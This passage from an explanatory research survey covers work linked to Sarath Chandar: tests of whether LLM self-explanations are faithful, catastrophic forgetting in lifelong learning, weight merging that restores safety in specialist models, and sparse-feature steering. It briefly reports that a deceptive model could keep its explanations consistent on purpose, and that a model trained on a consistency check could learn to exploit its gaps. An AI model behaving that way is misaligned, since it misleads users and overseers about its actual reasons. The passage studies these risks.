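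Llama 2 70B gave faithful counterfactuals only on IMDB, and faithful feature attributions only on RTE and bAbI-1. Its redaction results were close to its attribution results. On the IMDB film reviews, the most faithful kind of explanation was the counterfactual for Llama 2, feature attribution for Mistral and redaction for Falcon 40B. Mistral was far better than every other model, including a Llama 2 model ten times its size, at listing the important words in a review. Larger models usually did better, but Falcon 40B did worse than Falcon 7B at redacting the bAbI-1 puzzles.

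Rewording the requests made little difference to Llama 2 70B's results, so the wording of a single prompt can't explain its failures. The exception was counterfactuals on the two multiple-choice tasks, where several answers could count as different unless the prompt specifies one.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't generally trust self-explanations, since a user can't know in advance which combinations of model, task and explanation will work. They also see no reason to trust free-form explanations more, because the check can't test them. Both are reasonable defaults, though the second rests on a lack of evidence.

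Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a model that fails with six prompts might succeed with a seventh, so their results don't prove that it is unable to explain itself. But they argue that ordinary users won't search for the right wording, so even one natural prompt that produces unfaithful explanations is a serious problem. The check also assumes that the model treats hidden words as missing information. The researchers are reassured by the similar results for attribution and redaction, because in redaction the model writes the altered text itself. This is weak reassurance, since both texts contain the same marker, which could disrupt the model equally in both.

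Madsen and colleagues designed their check to work on models accessed through an API, but they left out the most popular ones, ChatGPT and GPT-4, for two reasons. OpenAI kept updating the models, so nobody could have reproduced the results. The licence also contained an indemnity clause, and the researchers feared that they could be liable for damages if they published unflattering findings.

### What a pass is worth

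A model could pass every redaction test by hiding the entire text. Madsen and colleagues call such an explanation faithful but not very useful. They didn't see this happen, but a milder version appears in one of their RTE examples, which asks whether a news report implies that Microsoft's Hotmail had raised its storage to 250MB. Llama 2's list of important words included "Google", "Yahoo" and "Lycos", rivals that have no bearing on the question. The explanation still passed because the list also included the words that did matter, and the test penalises only omissions.

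A counterfactual has a different limitation because it shows only one edit that would change the decision. Suppose hiring software rejects the chess player and, when asked for such an edit, adds two years of experience. The explanation passes the test because the edited résumé succeeds in a new chat. But the recruiter would never find out that deleting "Women's" might have worked just as well.

The hardest case is a model that passes without any access to its own workings. Madsen and colleagues suggest that a model might imitate people so well, both when it classifies a text and when it edits one, that its explanations match its behaviour. They would count those explanations as faithful, but matching behaviour isn't enough to make an explanation faithful, as Olah's transcoder showed.

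Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) had already argued, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, that existing tests compare a model's outputs under different inputs without examining how the model computes them. Such tests measure self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could use different parameters to produce its answer and its explanation, and a deceptive model could keep the two consistent on purpose. When they ran several published tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the results differed widely, which would be surprising if all the tests measured faithfulness.

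Madsen and colleagues mention the objection without answering it, but there are two possible replies. First, if consistency is necessary, failing the check still counts against an explanation, and the main findings of 2024 are failed checks. This reply has limits, since the Ned Kelly list failed because it was incomplete, not because it named the wrong words. Second, a counterfactual is a claim about behaviour, namely that a particular edit would change the answer. Running the model on the edited text tests that claim directly, whatever happens inside the model. A pass therefore shows something true and useful about the model, but not that the model has given its actual reason.

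Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure, CC-SHAP, that uses more than the final outputs. It is based on Shapley values, which average the effect of revealing a word over the different sets of other words that could already be visible. In an invented example, a model gives the review "not good" a 50% chance of being positive with both words hidden, 90% with only "good" visible, 40% with only "not" visible and 10% with both visible. Revealing "not" lowers the chance by 10 points if "good" is hidden and by 80 if it is visible, so the value of "not" is −45. Revealing "good" raises the chance by 40 points if "not" is hidden and lowers it by 30 if it is visible, so the value of "good" is +5. The two values add up to −40, which is the fall from 50% to 10%.

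CC-SHAP calculates these values once for the answer and once for the explanation, then compares them. If "not" drove the answer but barely influenced the explanation, the score is low. Parcalabescu and Frank still describe this as a measure of consistency, because the model can rely on the same words in both cases but use them differently.

### Comparing explanations with neural activity

Chandar later worked with researchers in Paris on a method that does examine the model's internal states. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to identify the concepts an explanation mentions, then tests whether each concept plays a part in the computation that produced the answer. The score is the share of concepts that do, so an explanation scores 75% if three of its four concepts play a part.

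They first tried questions that take two steps to answer. To name the home country of the director of *Persona*, a model should first identify Ingmar Bergman and then recall that he was Swedish. If the model's explanation mentions Bergman, the method translates the model's internal states into words and counts the explanation as faithful if his name appears there at least once.

| Model | Correct answers | Faithful explanations of correct answers | Faithful explanations of wrong answers |
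|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.1% | 48.4% | 57.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.6% | 60.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.3% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 51.1% | 32.6% |

Explanations of correct answers were more faithful for every model except the smallest, and larger Gemma models did better on correct answers. But even when the models answered correctly, the method found the right intermediate name only 48% to 65% of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes took a shortcut, such as associating the film directly with Sweden. The translation may also have missed a name that was there. As with all probing, finding the name doesn't show that the model used it.

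Their second experiment gives stronger evidence because it changes the model's internal states. For each concept, they average the internal states for texts that contain it and subtract the average for texts that don't. The difference is a direction that represents the concept. They then remove that direction while the model classifies a text and measure whether the probability of its answer changes. On news articles, 96.0% of the concepts in Gemma 2 9B's explanations of correct answers mattered by this test, compared with 74.0% for the larger 27B model. On legal clauses, the 9B model's figure was only 56.0%. As in the 2024 study, which used a very different method, faithfulness depended on the task and the model.

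The score has a serious weakness because it measures only whether the concepts in an explanation matter, not whether the explanation leaves out others that matter more. Hiring software that mentioned only experience would score 100% if experience had some influence, even if "Women's" had decided the case.

Bhan and colleagues also found a direction in the models' internal states that separates faithful explanations from unfaithful ones with moderate accuracy. Shifting the Gemma models' internal states along this direction as the models wrote turned about 9% to 11% of unfaithful explanations into faithful ones. The gain is modest, and it was measured with the same score used to define the direction.

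### Training for consistency

In the thesis, Madsen suggests using the self-consistency check as a reward in training. A model trained this way could learn to exploit gaps in the check, for example by rewriting every review from scratch. Madsen therefore proposes training on one kind of explanation, such as counterfactuals, and testing on the others. If the model improved on those too, that would suggest it had become better at explaining itself in general.

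In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) tried a related approach on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote five explanations for each answer to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ranked the words of the question by how much they influenced the answer and by how much they influenced each explanation. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, then trained each model to prefer the explanation with the highest correlation over the one with the lowest.

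The correlations were low before training. On one set of common-sense questions, with importance scores from LIME, the worst of the 8-billion-parameter model's five explanations averaged 0.05 and the best averaged 0.32. With a gradient method, the figures were 0.34 and 0.49. Correlations were not consistently higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, unlike in most of Bhan and colleagues' results.

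Training raised consistency without reducing accuracy, and the gains carried over to other sets of questions. They did not carry over from one importance measure to another, so a model that improved when measured with LIME did not improve in the same way when measured with gradients. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the two methods capture different notions of relevance. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to train models to be faithful, because it suggests that the models learned to satisfy a particular measure. The training failed this test across measures, which resembles the one Madsen proposed.

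### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. This text can affect the answer as well as describe it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested such reasoning by planting a hint in the question, such as a suggested answer. If the hint changed the model's answer but the reasoning never mentioned it, they judged the reasoning unfaithful. Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not detect the hint's influence, and so could hardly report it. Even if they are right, the reasoning still leaves out what changed the answer.

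Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, inserted mistakes into the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. An unchanged answer suggests that the model wasn't relying on those steps, but Madsen and colleagues point out that the model could also have treated the mistake as a typo. Both groups found that faithfulness varied with the model and the task.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, still calls the faithfulness of self-explanations questionable, partly because asking a model to explain a decision may change the decision. This is a real problem when the reasoning comes before the answer, but much less of one in the experiments of Madsen and of Bhan, where the model had already answered. The paper also argues that existing tests don't suit self-explanations, partly because small changes in a prompt can alter a model's output for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.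 The six wordings tried in 2024 were an early attempt to deal with this, on one model.

The newer measurements come from fairly small models. The largest model whose explanations Bhan and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters, and the largest that Admoni and colleagues tested had 8 billion. Both teams studied explanations that the models wrote after answering. A company can't use the teams' rates to infer how often a leading model of late 2026 reports its reasoning faithfully, especially if that model reasons at length before it replies.

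## Lifelong learning and keeping trained models trustworthy

A test of a model's explanations covers only the version of the model tested. Companies keep training their models afterwards, and each update can change behaviour that somebody has already checked. Chandar's Canada Research Chair is in lifelong learning, a more general version of this problem in which a model must keep its earlier abilities as new tasks or data arrive.

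Suppose a developer trains a network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then trains it to sort news articles by topic. In ordinary fine-tuning, only the second task matters, but in lifelong learning the network must still do both. Often it can't, because the second round of training changes the weights that handled the first task. Its accuracy on reviews might fall from 90% to 60%, a loss called catastrophic forgetting. Developers can avoid this by retraining from scratch on all the data, but that takes a lot of computing power when the model is large.

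According to Mila, Chandar created the Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents in 2022 to promote research on the subject. He was its program chair in 2022 and 2023.

### Why pre-trained models forget less

Most language models start with pre-training, a long first round of training on general data. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*, Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2021) asked whether pre-training protects a network from forgetting later. Chandar was one of the four authors, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2023.

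They compared pre-trained networks with networks of the same design that started from random weights. They used DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, for text and ResNet-18 for images, and averaged the results over five task sequences. They also removed 267 categories from the image pre-training data because these overlapped with a later test.

To measure forgetting, they took the best accuracy the network had reached on each earlier task, subtracted its final accuracy on that task, and averaged the differences. If a network peaked at 90% on reviews and 80% on news, but scores 70% and 76% after learning a third task, its forgetting is (20 + 4) / 2 = 12 points.

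| Task sequence | Forgetting from random weights | Forgetting after pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Five similar topic-sorting tasks | 26.4 points | 9.5 points |
| Five diverse text tasks | 36.7 | 16.7 |
| Five similar image tasks | 23.7 | 7.1 |
| Five diverse image tasks | 51.5 | 38.3 |

The topic-sorting tasks give the cleanest comparison because both kinds of network learned each new task almost equally well (94.2% and 95.2%) before forgetting it. On the diverse text tasks, a randomly initialised network that kept training on old examples lost 21.6 points, and a pre-trained network with no protection against forgetting lost less.

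Mehta and colleagues also conclude that larger models forget less. This was true on the five diverse text tasks, where BERT-large lost 10.2 points and DistilBERT, which has a fifth as many parameters, lost 16.7. But on a harder sequence of 15 tasks, BERT-large lost 23.4 points and DistilBERT 18.8. BERT-large had learned those tasks better, so its accuracy had further to fall, and it still finished with the higher accuracy.

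Their explanation concerns the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Picture the loss on the first task as a landscape, with the trained network at the bottom of a valley. Training on a second task moves the weights away from the bottom. In a wide, flat valley, this raises the first task's loss less than it would in a narrow one. If w₁ and w₂ are the weights after the first and second tasks, and L₁ is the loss on the first task, then approximately:

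L₁(w₂) − L₁(w₁) ≤ ½ λ ‖w₂ − w₁‖²

Here λ is the greatest curvature of the loss at its minimum. For a move of length 1, the loss can rise by at most about 2 if λ is 4, and by at most about 0.2 if λ is 0.4.

Mehta and colleagues checked this by measuring how much the loss could rise near the bottom of each valley. On the diverse image tasks, pre-training cut this sharpness from 2.1 to 0.1. On the topic-sorting tasks, it cut sharpness only from 10.4 to 8.8, yet forgetting fell by almost two-thirds, so flatness is probably only part of the explanation.

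They then trained networks with sharpness-aware minimization, which seeks weights whose loss stays low when they are changed slightly. On the diverse image tasks, this reduced the pre-trained network's forgetting from 38.3 to 25.6 points. But the measured sharpness of the pre-trained networks hardly changed, so it isn't clear that a flatter loss was the reason.

### Training a large language model further

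The networks in that study were small, and each task was short. Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues, including Chandar, worked at a much larger scale in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025). Their models had 99 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of French, then German. Continued pre-training is a harder test than fine-tuning because it typically uses far more data, and the risk of forgetting grows with the number of training steps.

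The researchers combined two older techniques. One is replay, in which the program stores old examples and uses them to make up 25% or 50% of each new batch.

Gradient alignment aims to make what a model learns from one example compatible with what it learns from others. A gradient gives the direction in which an example pushes the weights. If the gradients for a French and an English example are (2, 1) and (1, 1), their dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, which is positive, so learning from one also helps with the other. If the English gradient were (−1, −1), the dot product would be −3, and learning from the French example would undo some of what the model had learned about English. A method called Reptile encourages gradients to agree with very little extra computation. Every 500 batches, it moves the weights back towards their earlier values, keeping only a tenth of the change. Over many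 batches, this approximately favours weights for which the gradients agree.

These are the results for the largest model, where a lower loss is better:

| Training method | English loss after the English stage | English loss at the end | Average loss in all three languages at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither technique | 1.90 | 2.00 | 1.47 |
| Reptile only | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.33 |
| 25% replay | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.08 |
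| 50% replay | 1.10 | 1.17 | 0.97 |
| 25% replay and Reptile | 0.95 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| 50% replay and Reptile | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.86 |

Abbes and colleagues conclude that both techniques reduce forgetting at every model size. The table supports a weaker claim for this model, whose English loss rose by only 0.10 both without either technique and with 25% replay. Most of the gap existed after the English stage, when the model had no earlier language to forget. The evidence is stronger for the 560-million-parameter model, whose English loss rose by 0.90 without either technique and 0.63 with 25% replay.

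The combined method also did well on three English benchmarks, where the largest model averaged 77.1% with 50% replay and Reptile, compared with 69.3% for plain sequential training and 76.0% for a model trained on all three languages together.

Replay at 25% adds a third to the computation for each new token, and replay at 50% doubles it. Abbes and colleagues estimate that the first 25% is a better use of computing power than a larger model, but that going from 25% to 50% is not. They tested only one order of languages, but found a similar pattern when they extended the sequence to Arabic and Japanese for a model with 1 billion parameters.

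### Learning from a database's history

A model that keeps learning should not always retain everything it has learned, because some of its training data may turn out to be wrong. Biologists add millions of proteins to the public UniProt database each year, while curators and automated checks remove millions of others. Some of the removed entries are duplicates, and others come from pseudogenes, stretches of DNA that look like genes but don't produce a working protein.

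*CoPeP* (Patil, Malviya and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Chandar's lab, uses ten yearly releases of this data, from 2015 to 2024. It compares six methods of training a protein language model on each release in turn, including plain sequential training. The model has 120 million parameters and reads amino acids much as other language models read words.

Their version of replay picks old proteins in proportion to the number of database releases that contain them, so a protein found in five releases comes up five times as often as one found in a single release. Two other methods are meant to make the model unlearn the removed proteins. The remaining two are meant to keep the network adaptable, for example by shrinking its weights and adding noise before training on each new year of data.

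The main measure was perplexity on 10,000 proteins whose existence experiments had confirmed. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as unsure about a hidden amino acid as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. Using the data's time order improved perplexity by up to 7% over training on all ten years together. Patil and colleagues suggest that the jointly trained model did worse because it learned from entries that curators later removed. In a separate experiment, a model trained only on proteins present in both the 2022 and 2024 releases had 2.5% better perplexity than one trained on the full 2024 release, despite using only 64% of the data.

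The confirmed proteins come mostly from well-studied organisms, and many have been in the database for years. Replay favours the same kind of protein, so this test overstates its performance. No method was best on all 31 further tasks. Replay did poorly at predicting the effects of mutations, where one of the unlearning methods was among the best. Patil and colleagues treat each yearly release as a separate task, but they don't measure forgetting, because the distribution of natural proteins stays the same from one task to the next.

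### Adding safety to a specialist model

Training a chatbot on medical text can weaken its earlier training to refuse harmful requests. Other specialist models were never trained to refuse them. Replay often can't help, because a hospital that downloads an open model usually gets the weights but not the training data.

Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, proposed a remedy that needs only the weights. Chandar is the last author of the paper, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2025. Their method, MergeAlign, starts from three models with the same architecture: a base model θ, a specialist trained from it, and a general-purpose version trained to follow instructions safely. Subtracting the base weights from the specialist's gives a domain vector, τ_d. Subtracting them from the safe model's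 gives an alignment vector, τ_a. The merged model adds both changes to the base:

θ_merged = θ + τ_d + τ_a

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.58 in the medical model and 0.47 in the safe one. The changes are +0.08 and −0.03, and adding both to the base weight gives a merged weight of 0.55. Doing this for every weight takes three or four minutes on one graphics processor, with no further training.

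Thakkar and colleagues tested the method on medical and financial versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They used 659 prompts written to provoke harmful answers and 3,021 prompts from the BeaverTails dataset. Other language models judged whether the replies were safe. The medical score is the average of five benchmarks.

| Model | Safe replies to provocative prompts | Safe replies on BeaverTails | Medical score |
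|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose safe model | 98.8% | 99.3% | 58.1 |
| Medical specialist | 29.7% | 67.8% | 61.4 |
| Specialist after brief safety training | 45.8% | 81.5% | 59.8 |
| MergeAlign | 98.3% | 99.7% | 61.3 |

In one example, when asked how to make a walkway slippery, a specialist model listed several ways, while the merged model warned that people could fall. In finance, the share of safe replies to the provocative prompts rose from 53.0% to 97.9%. The average domain score fell only from 74.5 to 74.1, though the merged model gained almost nine points on one financial benchmark and lost almost seven on another, which involves answering questions about financial reports in conversation.

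The comparison with safety training is somewhat unfair. Thakkar and colleagues did that training with 7,000 examples and LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights. Merging draws on all the safety training that Meta had given its own model. When the researchers trained every weight of the medical model, safe replies on BeaverTails rose to 89.6%, though the medical score fell to 58.6.

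Both specialists came from the base version of Llama 3, which gave safe replies to only 22.6% of the provocative prompts. The experiments therefore show that merging can make a specialist safer even if it never had safety training, but they don't directly test whether merging can restore safety that a model has lost. The prompts were also general, so a hospital would still need to check for dangerous medical advice. Thakkar and colleagues plan tests of this kind.

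Merging a Qwen model specialised in maths with its safe counterpart made it worse at maths and less safe, although the same procedure worked for a coding model. The researchers suspect that mathematical reasoning is very sensitive to changes in the weights. Adding two useful changes to a model's weights does not guarantee that they will work together, so developers have to test each merged model.

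### Steering through sparse features

Activation steering alters a model's internal states as it runs and, unlike merging, leaves its weights unchanged. Bhan and colleagues used a form of it to shift Gemma models towards more faithful explanations. One difficulty is superposition, in which the same internal numbers represent many features at once. A change meant to make a model more cautious might also affect its tone, and an engineer would struggle to see why.

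Bayat, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, including Chandar, tried to avoid this with sparse autoencoders in *Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces* (2025). A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates an internal state into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, then reconstructs the state from them. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. Bayat and colleagues compared pairs of prompts that differed in a chosen behaviour to find the features specific to it. They could then strengthen those features to encourage the behaviour or suppress them to discourage it.

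In experiments on Gemma 2 models, this gave finer control over behaviour. Larger autoencoders also produced steering features that each came closer to representing a single concept, which should make it easier to see what an intervention changes.

Researchers disagree about whether sparse features steer models better than simpler methods. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. The benchmark came out a month before Bayat and colleagues' method, so it is evidence about sparse autoencoders in general. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) partly rebuts *AXBENCH*, reporting that sparse autoencoders could match LoRA if researchers chose and labelled the features properly. Much seems to depend on how researchers pick the features, the step that Bayat and colleagues' paired prompts address.

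Steering can also have side effects. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, strengthening the features involved in refusing unsafe requests made the model better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training) but worse on several ordinary benchmarks, even when the inputs were safe. Changing a feature can evidently affect more than the behaviour it is named for.

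### Chandar's own positions

Chandar's Mila profile lists AI alignment, explainable AI and trustworthy AI among his research topics but doesn't include his views on them. Every work in Chandar Research Lab's *Publications by Sarath Chandar*, which runs to 2025, has co-authors, so the 2024 call for a new paradigm in interpretability is a joint position. The proposal to reward models for consistent explanations comes from Madsen's thesis and shouldn't be credited to Chandar.
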